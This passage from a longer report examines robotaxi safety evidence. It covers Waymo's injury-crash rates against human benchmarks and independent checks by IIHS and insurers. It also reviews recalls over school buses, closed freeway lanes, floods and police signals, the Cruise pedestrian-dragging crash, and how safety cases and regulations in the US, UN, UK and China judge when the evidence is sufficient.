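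Subtracting the totals that Waymo (2026) published for the period to the end of March from the latest totals leaves roughly 50 million more recent miles. Over those miles, human drivers would have had about 160 injury crashes and Waymo had about 28, a reduction of a little over 80%. Human drivers would also have had about eight serious crashes. Waymo recorded no new ones, although recent cases are the most likely to still lack a police report. The crash rate has stayed low while the software and the service area changed, which is better evidence than the total alone, but it can't rule out a dangerous fault in the next release.

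Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, because police records omit vehicles that nobody hit. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes one from October 2025. A routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Just over two minutes later, an SUV swerved round it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Excluding such crashes keeps the comparison consistent, but it leaves out a kind of harm that a car prone to stopping in bad places may cause more often than a human driver does.

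Crash counts leave out dangerous acts that don't end in a crash, such as when a Waymo in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent's mistake. According to the NTSB, six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed. Austin's school district has reported several similar incidents. If one such pass in 10,000 injured a child, a fleet could pass stopped buses hundreds of times before an injury appeared in the figures.

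### Objections and replies

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argues that even if they are, there are better ways to make roads safer. Waymo replies that cities can have both robotaxis and these other measures, because private money pays for its cars and lower speed limits would make its own passengers safer too. Quartz (2026) reports a narrower objection from analysts, which is that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The results therefore may not carry over to other roads.

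Critics also object that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues distinguish between how people actually drive and how well a person could drive, and write that a lower crash rate than humans' does not by itself make a service "safe". Waymo says it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Its benchmark is reasonable for a city deciding whether more robotaxis would reduce injuries, but a passenger who would otherwise ride with a careful driver would need a different one.

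Empty cars make the injury figures look better, because a robotaxi with nobody inside has fewer people who could be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared with human ones, 31 involved an empty car. About 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when somebody was inside. Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes have also fallen by 82%. Empty cars may explain part of the reduction in injuries, but not the similar reduction in airbag crashes.

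Robotaxis could also add traffic. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 82% below the human rate, so its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. But a ride that replaces a bus trip or a walk takes no human driver off the road, so it adds some risk however good the software is.

### Checks by other researchers

Teoh and his colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Waymo estimates how many crashes people fail to report and adds them to the human total. The IIHS team instead removed the minor robotaxi crashes that people would not have reported. They read accounts of 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024, involving several companies, and kept the 736 that were crashes on public roads with the automation driving. For each crash, they judged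 whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own result. The study had too little data to compare the rates reliably for some road users. Waymo had only three crashes with cyclists, so its rate for those crashes could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to more than three times as high.

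Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on both benchmarks, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS gives 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of this gap. Much of the rest probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards dense streets and from the larger area that IIHS used. Across all locations, the human rates are 3.77 and 1.49. Even with the least favourable figures, Waymo's own count of 0.67 and the IIHS benchmark of 1.49, Waymo's cars have 55% fewer injury crashes.

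Most operators don't publish their mileage, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, November 2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. It uses a language model to sort reports from all American operators of automated driving systems (ADS) and compares 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

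Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of automated cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share was 23% to 46% of the human figure, depending on which incidents counted as serious enough to compare. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 19% to 56%. Automated cars were hit from behind about eight times for every time they rear-ended another vehicle. These results cannot show whether the cars crash less often, since the share of one type also falls if other types become more common. But they fit Waymo's figures, in which junction and single-vehicle crashes fell the most.

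Jang also found reason for caution in assigning blame from the companies' own accounts of their crashes. In 26 cases, data on where the vehicles touched showed that the automated car had struck the other one, but the language model, using the written accounts, identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but the IIHS team used the same kind of account to judge who had caused each crash.

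Insurance claims are another source of evidence. In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, summarised in Jang's insurance paper, Di Lillo and colleagues found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. These rates were 88% and 92% below those of human-driven cars in the same areas. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against recent models alone, which have better safety equipment, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference. The study is not independent, because Waymo took part in it. Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction in their rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 99%.

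Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's reports on 78 driverless crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In 24 other crashes, somebody hit the Waymo from a different direction, and in two, nobody hit it.

Responsibility was mixed or unclear in the other four. In one, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles an hour. Waymo says a human driver could not have slowed as much, but a cautious driver might have been driving more slowly at drop-off time. In another, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona. The car ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

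### Other companies

No other operator has published a record that outsiders can check in the same way. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to March 2026, but it removes the descriptions from its public crash reports. Understanding AI counted five injury crashes between August and March for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and two for May Mobility, which runs small services in several American cities. Some of those cars had a safety driver. In one May Mobility crash, the safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the wheel, which kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant. These counts are almost useless for judging risk without mileage, because two crashes would be a good record over 10 million miles but a terrible one over 100,000.

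The largest gap in the public crash record is in China. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, said in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. That would be enough for a good estimate of its injury rate, but the Chinese government releases no crash data. Steven Shladover, who compared crash rates in San Francisco, told Understanding AI that censors also remove posts about automated cars crashing or having problems. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the public record whether Apollo Go is as safe as Waymo or much less safe.

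### Ordinary roads and rare situations

Most robotaxi crashes happen in ordinary conditions. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison, 62 were on dry roads, and in 28 the car was standing still. Most driving also happens in ordinary conditions, so these counts are consistent with the earlier emphasis on rare situations. Wet roads accounted for 3% of the crashes. If they made up 1% of Waymo's miles, their crash rate per mile was about three times that of dry roads, and if they made up 6%, it was about half. IIHS could not tell which because it had no mileage by road condition.

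Research that matches conditions more closely does find differences between automated and human driving. Jang cites a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that compared 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assistance cars with 35,113 crashes of human-driven cars. The first group did better in most situations, but its crashes were 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely during turns. Those figures include cars that a person was supposed to be driving, so they may not apply to robotaxis.

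Something very unusual, such as a passenger stepping out of a moving car, can also happen on a dry road. Many of the ordinary crashes in Waymo's record began with a common human mistake, like failing to stop behind a stationary vehicle. The car's own questionable decisions more often came in unfamiliar circumstances, such as being on a freeway it was not cleared to use. A low overall injury rate is good evidence that the software handles everyday traffic well, because nearly all the miles were driven in everyday traffic. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles would have occurred about three times in the whole record, so even if the car handled it badly every time, the totals would hardly change.

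## Failures on the road that testing did not prevent

Crash totals hardly change when a rare failure injures nobody, so regulators also examine individual incidents. A company that finds a safety defect in its cars must file a recall report with NHTSA describing the defect, how the company found it and how it will fix it. Recalled robotaxis seldom go to a garage, because the operator owns the fleet and can usually install new software or change where the cars drive. Waymo filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. They concerned school buses, floods, closed freeway lanes (twice) and police directing traffic, all of which a human driver would expect to encounter eventually.

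### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away along the bus's other side.

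Waymo traced this kind of behaviour to a clash between two parts of its software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car moved off.

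Engineers had programmed the cars to stop for school buses, but a change elsewhere in the software interfered with this. Miles driven on earlier releases were therefore a poor guide to how the new one would behave. The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet.

Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed new software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company said it believed the cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district disagreed and, in a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*,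 2025). Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road when the car passed the bus.

Some of those five cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo took 12 days to install it. Later incidents are stronger evidence against the repair. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began a review of the repair, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Atlanta's public schools had recorded six violations, in addition to the 19 in Austin.

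The repair did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the following year included about nine months of school. If, for example, there were 12 incidents before the repair and 18 after it, the monthly rate would have fallen from six to two, even though most incidents came afterwards. Nobody can check whether the rate fell without NHTSA's full count. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

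At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The software had stopped the car correctly, but the request for remote help introduced another way for the same error to happen.

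### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The company repaired the software and the cars did it again.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1, in Phoenix | Began a review on 20 April |
| 19 April | 5, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures |
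| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, installed new software and began to return on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped driving on freeways across the country |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first three rows. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise closure signs on the ramps. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which could lead a car to enter a closed lane. The June software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight and slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone.

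That repair did not stop the incidents. The autumn figures, which Rivers takes from the November recall, include eight in just over five weeks. Waymo's next update, on 6 November, failed within days. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that after this update three more cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones.

Also on 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or hold the vehicles behind them to clear the road ahead. A Waymo tried to overtake the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

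On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. According to Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) adds that the department saw this continue despite an earlier restriction and corrections Waymo had made after May. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets, and on 19 November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars. It has not finished a software repair, so the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

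By October, closed lanes were in the "known unsafe" group of ISO 21448. Waymo had already issued one recall over them and written software to handle them. But "a closed lane" is only a functional scenario, a description in words. Real closures differ in their arrangement of cones, signs, lorries and lighting, so software that handles last month's closures may misread the next one. Engineers can therefore identify a dangerous scenario and work on it without knowing when they have finished.

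### Police signals and flooded roads

The other recall of 19 November followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. A human driver would normally assume that an order to wait still applied while a bus passed in front of the officer. To do the same, software has to remember the order as well as recognise the gesture. (Uber's software had a related weakness in Tempe, where it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.)

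Officers directing traffic are a familiar problem for automated cars, so this situation was also foreseen, although the blocked view may not have been. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November. One month of driving is too little to show whether the update works, especially as the fault seems to occur only when something blocks the car's view of an officer at the wrong moment.

The flood recall began with a single empty car, which reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The perception software had worked and the error was in how the car responded, so better cameras or more test images of puddles would not have helped.

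On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 of its driverless cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The company was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May. The restriction works only if Waymo can predict where water will collect, which is hard in a sudden storm.

### The Cruise crash

The most harmful failure involved a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

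Pulling over was meant as a safety measure, since the safest thing a driverless car can do after a minor bump is often to get out of the way of other traffic. Engineers who later investigated the crash for Cruise found that the software had misclassified the impact as one against the side of the car, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. Cruise's engineers had programmed a response to collisions, but that response was dangerous for a person trapped under the car.

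Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. According to a California State Assembly document, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. Its robotaxis never carried passengers without a driver again, so nobody learned whether the repair worked in driverless service.

### Many cars failing at once

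Most of the statistics in earlier sections treat failures as independent, but one cause can affect many cars, as it did in the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. A fire at a substation knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Again, engineers had foreseen the basic situation. Waymo said its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm what it has detected, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies came late. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with more confidence.

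If 800 cars ask for help at the same moment, 70 agents are on duty and each answer takes a minute, the last car waits more than 11 minutes. If the same 800 requests arrive evenly over a day, one comes every 108 seconds and hardly any car waits. In a test with one car at one dark junction, the car would get a prompt reply and cross safely. Testers could repeat this at every junction in the city without discovering the delay that simultaneous requests cause.

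The freeway incidents also came in groups, as one would expect of cars that share their software. If the three cars that entered a closure near Burlingame, California, on 5 November are among the eight in the table, 18 of the 24 incidents happened on four days.

A rate is harder to estimate when incidents happen in groups. If all 24 incidents were independent, chance alone would make the count uncertain by about 40% in either direction (1.96/√24). For grouped incidents, the uncertainty is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the squared group sizes, divided by the total number of incidents. If the other six incidents happened separately, that sum is 5² + 7² + 3² + 3² + 6 = 98, and the uncertainty is about 81% (1.96 × √98 / 24). The 24 incidents would then give about as much information as six independent ones.

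Shared software also lets the company correct every car with one update. Waymo needed 12 days to update its whole fleet after the school-bus fault, and less than a day to apply the flood restriction. Nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. But a mistaken update spreads the same way, as the August release did.

### What one case is worth

A case report can prove that a failure is possible, and a good one explains how it happened. The school-bus report and the Cruise crash both offer lessons that no crash rate could have supplied. The school-bus report is useful to any developer whose cars are designed to avoid blocking buses, even one that has never had such an incident. The Cruise crash shows that software must identify what a car has hit before moving the car.

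A single case can also be evidence of others. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation based on one media report from Atlanta. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. That judgment was sensible, because most incidents are not filmed. If bystanders film one in ten, a single video suggests about ten incidents, although the true number could easily be two or thirty.

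Case reports cannot show how often a car fails, because they leave out the times it succeeds. At 1.5 violations a week, Austin's Waymos would have failed 1% of the time if they met 150 stopped school buses a week, but 0.01% of the time if they met 15,000. Austin's larger count also doesn't show that the cars behaved worse there than in Atlanta. The bus in the January incident had cameras to catch drivers who passed it, and a district with more cameras, more buses or more Waymos nearby would record more violations from the same software.

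Human drivers break the same law. On 12 January, five of them passed the bus in Austin, four while the Waymo was standing still. Waymo looked at human violation rates before deciding on the recall, and the comparison matters for estimating the total risk to children. It does not excuse the fault, because engineers can remove a fault from every car but have no such remedy for human impatience.

Even when the facts are clear, people may disagree about whether the car failed. NHTSA records that in the Santa Monica crash described earlier, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Readers may disagree about whether the crash was unavoidable or the car had plenty of warning to slow down.

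After a crash, the company involved usually supplies most of the facts. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that didn't mention its car had dragged a pedestrian. A regulator relying on that report would have recorded that the car hit the pedestrian and then stopped, and would have missed the most important fault.

### How the injury rate can still be low

These failures are compatible with Waymo's record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo says the faults behind the school-bus recall and the freeway incidents caused no collisions, so they did not add to the count. Even if each of the 25 recorded school-bus violations and 24 freeway incidents had injured somebody, Waymo's total would have risen from 183 injury crashes to 232, still 77% below the 1,024 expected from human drivers.

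For serious injuries, however, the same exercise removes almost all of Waymo's advantage. If all 49 incidents had ended in a serious injury, Waymo's total would rise from 3 to 52, compared with 58 for human drivers. That is an extreme assumption, and some of these incidents fall outside the period and roads in the comparison. But children beside a bus and workers on a freeway have little protection, so a crash there would more often be severe. A low overall injury rate is therefore less reassuring about these failures than about everyday traffic.

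Tests could also easily have missed these incidents. At about 4 million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 21 million miles between 1 October and 6 November, or about 2.6 million for each of the eight freeway incidents. If the incidents had happened independently, a million-mile test on the same mix of roads would have had about a two-in-three chance of finding none. Because they came in groups, the chance was higher. Testers who sought out road closures would have had a better chance of finding the failures, but they would have needed to choose the right closures.

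### Taking the car off the road

Waymo temporarily narrowed the operational design domain in response to both the floods and the closed lanes. This suits a company that can't yet show that a repair works. Engineers can't rely on new software until they have evidence that the car will recognise closures it has never seen, but they can check fairly thoroughly the map and the rule that keep it off freeways. They can also apply the rule within hours, while they look for the cause.

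Such a restriction can fail, as when a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 in October 2025. Keeping a car off the freeway also does not remove the risk from the journey, since the passenger may now take a longer route through junctions and past pedestrians. Waymo had been using freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so it probably lost a modest share of its service this time.

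Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. That would have kept the cars away from most school buses, but also off the road for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. No developer could honestly give such a guarantee, because urban driving cannot be exhaustively verified, so the restriction might never have ended.

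The company cannot avoid some hazards by restricting where and when the car drives. An officer may start directing traffic at any junction, and the power may fail in any district. The company therefore has to make the car handle these situations well enough, or be ready to stop the whole service when they arise.

A car that stays off freeways also gathers no evidence about how it would behave at the next closure. California will lift its order only when Waymo demonstrates that its corrections are effective. If the autumn rate was one incident per 2.6 million miles, then by the rule of three Waymo would need about 8 million miles without an incident, on the same mix of roads, to show with 95% confidence that the new rate is lower. The fleet drives that far in two weeks, but the order bars driverless testing on freeways as well as passenger service. In California, Waymo would therefore have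 to gather its evidence with safety drivers, on closed tracks or in simulation.

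## How engineers and regulators decide that the evidence is enough

California must decide how much evidence to require before Waymo's cars can return to its freeways. Engineers make a similar decision whenever they release new software, usually without a clear rule. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop and test automated driving systems about how they know when they have done enough.

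### What testers go by

The nine interviewees worked for nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium, and each spoke for about an hour. Most used several criteria, such as requirements written before the tests, coverage figures and collision counts. One company released its software in stages, each with a mileage target. When the figures weren't enough to decide, two of the nine relied partly on experience. Two others said time and resources affected how much testing they did.

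The researchers identified 13 challenges and sorted them into four groups.

| Area | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | Incomplete coverage; unrealistic generated scenarios; databases with less variety than real traffic |
| Match with the real car and road | The gap between simulation and reality; the difficulty of testing perception; software that behaves differently once installed in the car |
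| Running the tests | Unstable systems; failures that testers cannot reproduce; logs that are hard to retrieve; too little time and equipment |
| Judging the results | Unclear acceptance criteria; weak safety arguments for learned software; no public benchmarks for comparing companies |

The testers could add scenarios, for example by taking them from road recordings or generating them with AI. But none reported an established method for judging when the scenarios covered enough or were realistic enough. They also had no generally effective way to set the overall acceptance criteria, and running more tests would not give them one.

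Nine interviews cannot show that no such method exists. If one company in five had one, a random sample of nine companies would still miss them all 13% of the time. This sample wasn't random, since the researchers found seven of the nine participants through their own contacts, and none were based in the United States. The researchers also relied on what participants told them and didn't inspect any test records. Still, the answers fit the research described earlier, which describes many ways to find dangerous scenarios but no accepted measure of how many remain.

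An earlier interview study by Beringhoff and colleagues listed 31 challenges, compared with 13 in the later study. The count depends on how finely researchers divide the problems, so the drop doesn't mean that testers have solved 18 of them. Incomplete scenario coverage and unrealistic simulation appear in both studies.

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) checked whether published research answers testers' questions. Four practitioners at one carmaker proposed 12 questions, and five rated them for importance and urgency. The two top-rated questions, tied at 4.4 out of 5, were about end-to-end systems, in which one neural network handles everything from camera to steering. They were how this design changes testing and how to argue that the testing of such a system is complete.

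The researchers searched 1,389 papers and found 17 that addressed these questions. Sixteen proposed ways to generate critical scenarios, and only one dealt with completeness. Its method starts from a list of driving competencies, finds examples of each in real recordings and generates plausible variations. The carmaker's staff liked the approach, but it did not tell them what level of coverage to aim for. The search covered only end-to-end systems, so it left out most of the coverage research described earlier.

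Twenty-one practitioners took part in the project. Some confirmed a problem that Koopman and Widen had described, saying they had seen a system fail to detect people because of the colour of their clothing.

### Building a safety case

A safety case combines evidence from many sources in one argument.

Suppose a car turning right has to cross a cycle path, and a parked van hides part of the path. The car's developer claims that the car will not pull out in front of a cyclist hidden by the van. This claim is too broad to test directly, so the engineers divide it into smaller claims that together would make it true. They then attach evidence to each smaller claim and write down the assumptions behind that evidence.

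| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car starts to cross only if it can see 15 metres of empty cycle path | Simulated turns, and a program in the car that enforces the rule | The map shows the cycle path correctly |
| 15 metres is enough | The car clears the path in 3 seconds, and a cyclist riding at 5 m/s covers 15 metres in that time | Nobody rides faster than 5 m/s |
| The software detects every cyclist within those 15 metres | It missed none of 3,000 recorded cyclists | The recordings resemble the streets where the car will drive |

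If all three claims are true, any cyclist the car cannot see is at least 15 metres away and cannot reach the car before it clears the path.

A reviewer then looks for reasons the argument might fail. An electric bicycle at 25 kilometres an hour covers almost 21 metres in 3 seconds, so the second claim is false on any street where people ride electric bicycles. The engineers could make the car wait until it can see further, or choose routes that avoid the turn.

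The third claim is too strong for its evidence. By the rule of three, 3,000 detections without a miss show with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than one cyclist in 1,000. But if only 40 of the recordings were made at night, it could be missing as many as 7% of cyclists after dark. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate estimate for each set of conditions, such as the eight they define by rain, wind and time of day. They calculate the uncertainty remaining after n observations, counting both successes and failures, as 2/(n + 2). That gives 0.07% for the 2,960 daytime recordings and 4.8% for the 40 at night. These percentages measure how little evidence there is, not how often the software fails.

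A full safety case would repeat this exercise for many hazards. It rarely produces one overall probability. Herd and colleagues explain that developers usually have statistics for some components and rely on qualitative reasoning for the rest. The safety case also needs a claim that the list of hazards is good enough. Engineers can support that claim by describing how they searched for hazards and how often their cars still meet something new, but somebody has to judge whether this evidence is convincing.

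A well-organised safety case can also give false confidence. A British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the case had already assumed the aircraft was safe. A safety case for a car can mislead in the same way if the people preparing it look only for evidence that the car is safe, so independent reviewers need the time to examine it and the authority to reject it.

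### UL 4600, ISO 34502 and Waymo's method

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes that the developer must consider. It also calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim remains true in service. For the cycle path, one indicator could be how often a cyclist arrives from beyond the visible 15 metres before the car has cleared it. UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles, so two companies could both follow it and accept different levels of risk.

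ISO 34502, published in 2022, concentrates on scenario tests. It groups dangerous scenarios by what makes them difficult: problems with perception (such as glare), the behaviour of other traffic, or disturbances to the vehicle (such as a slippery road). The car should avoid crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and that a competent, careful driver could prevent, so testers can leave out crashes that no driver could have avoided. But the standard covers only motorways and similar roads with limited access, so a developer who used it for a city junction would have to add pedestrians, cyclists and crossing traffic.

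Waymo described its method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). The company groups hazards by whether they come from the design of the hardware and software, the car's behaviour on the road or the running of the service. It does not claim to have identified every situation. Before a release, it uses simulation and road data to predict the remaining risk and decides whether that risk is reasonable. It then compares the prediction with what the fleet does and revises the safety case.

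Predicting total risk is a sensible way to deal with unknown situations, because the prediction can be about right even if nobody has listed everything that contributes to the risk. It works best for common crashes, which soon show whether the prediction was wrong. For rare and severe crashes, Waymo may wait years to find out. Outsiders also cannot check the decision about a particular release, because Waymo has published its method but not the full safety case.

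### What approval requires in late 2026

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 come in two versions. One is a binding regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, including Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union. The other is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides how to put it into national law. The binding regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries notified object within the six months set by a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). UN News (2026) had expected the rules to take effect sooner, within about a month.

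Both versions require a safety case and a safety management system, meaning the procedures a company uses to find and control risks. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an authority or a designated assessor reviews the case and checks whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. The manufacturer must use simulation, track tests and road tests, then monitor its cars in service and report significant safety events. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the company's procedures, its safety case and later monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks.

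| | Status in December 2026 | Tests | Safety argument | After release | Person in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation | Due in force at the end of January 2027 | Simulation, track and road | Safety case, reviewed by an authority | Monitoring and reporting | Only if the system may hand over to a driver |
| US federal | No dedicated safety rule in force as of May 2026; several proposals | None specific to automated driving | None required | Crash reports and recalls | Not required |
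| California | In force | Company's own, in stages | Company certifies that the car is safe | Reports; the state can restrict or suspend permits | Safety driver in the first stage |
| UK | Act passed in 2024; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Details left to regulations | Details left to regulations | Monitoring, investigations and penalties | A person in the car or a licensed operator |
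| China | Published; applies to new types from July 2027 | Company's own, then third-party tests | Safety dossier, audited | Oversight throughout the vehicle's life | A driver ready to take over at Level 3 |

American car makers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal standards, and the law requires those standards to be practicable and objective. A braking distance fits this system, but a safety case is an argument, and somebody has to judge whether it is convincing. NHTSA asked for public comments on the UN template in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), and it plans to identify driving competencies and assess them with objective, repeatable tests. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is working on requirements for how automated cars behave on the road. Such tests would be easier to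 enforce than a safety case, but a car could pass a fixed set of them and still fail in situations just outside that set, as the open-source autopilots did.

Other federal decisions have dealt mainly with the vehicle's equipment. In June, the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles built only to drive themselves (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). The following month, Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). Removing a brake pedal that no one would use makes sense, but it does not show that the software brakes at the right time.

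The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for federal regulators. A House committee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026 (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). Smart Cities Dive reports that, under the draft Congress discussed in January, manufacturers would certify their own safety cases, and states could not regulate a vehicle that had one on file. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to this extension of federal authority. A single set of rules would be simpler for companies that operate in many states, but if nobody independent had to accept the safety case, the draft could remove a state's power to intervene without providing an equivalent check.

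California currently provides much of that check. A company moves through the permit stages described earlier and, before deployment, must certify that it has tested its cars and considers them safe. The state can act on what the cars do, as it did with the freeway order, without having found a flaw in the company's argument beforehand. Since July 2026, police have also been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

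The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 mainly concerns who is responsible. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat may still have to take over when the car signals, but is not liable for how the car drives itself. If nobody in the car has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. In 2025, the government announced that it would allow pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026, before the full scheme begins.

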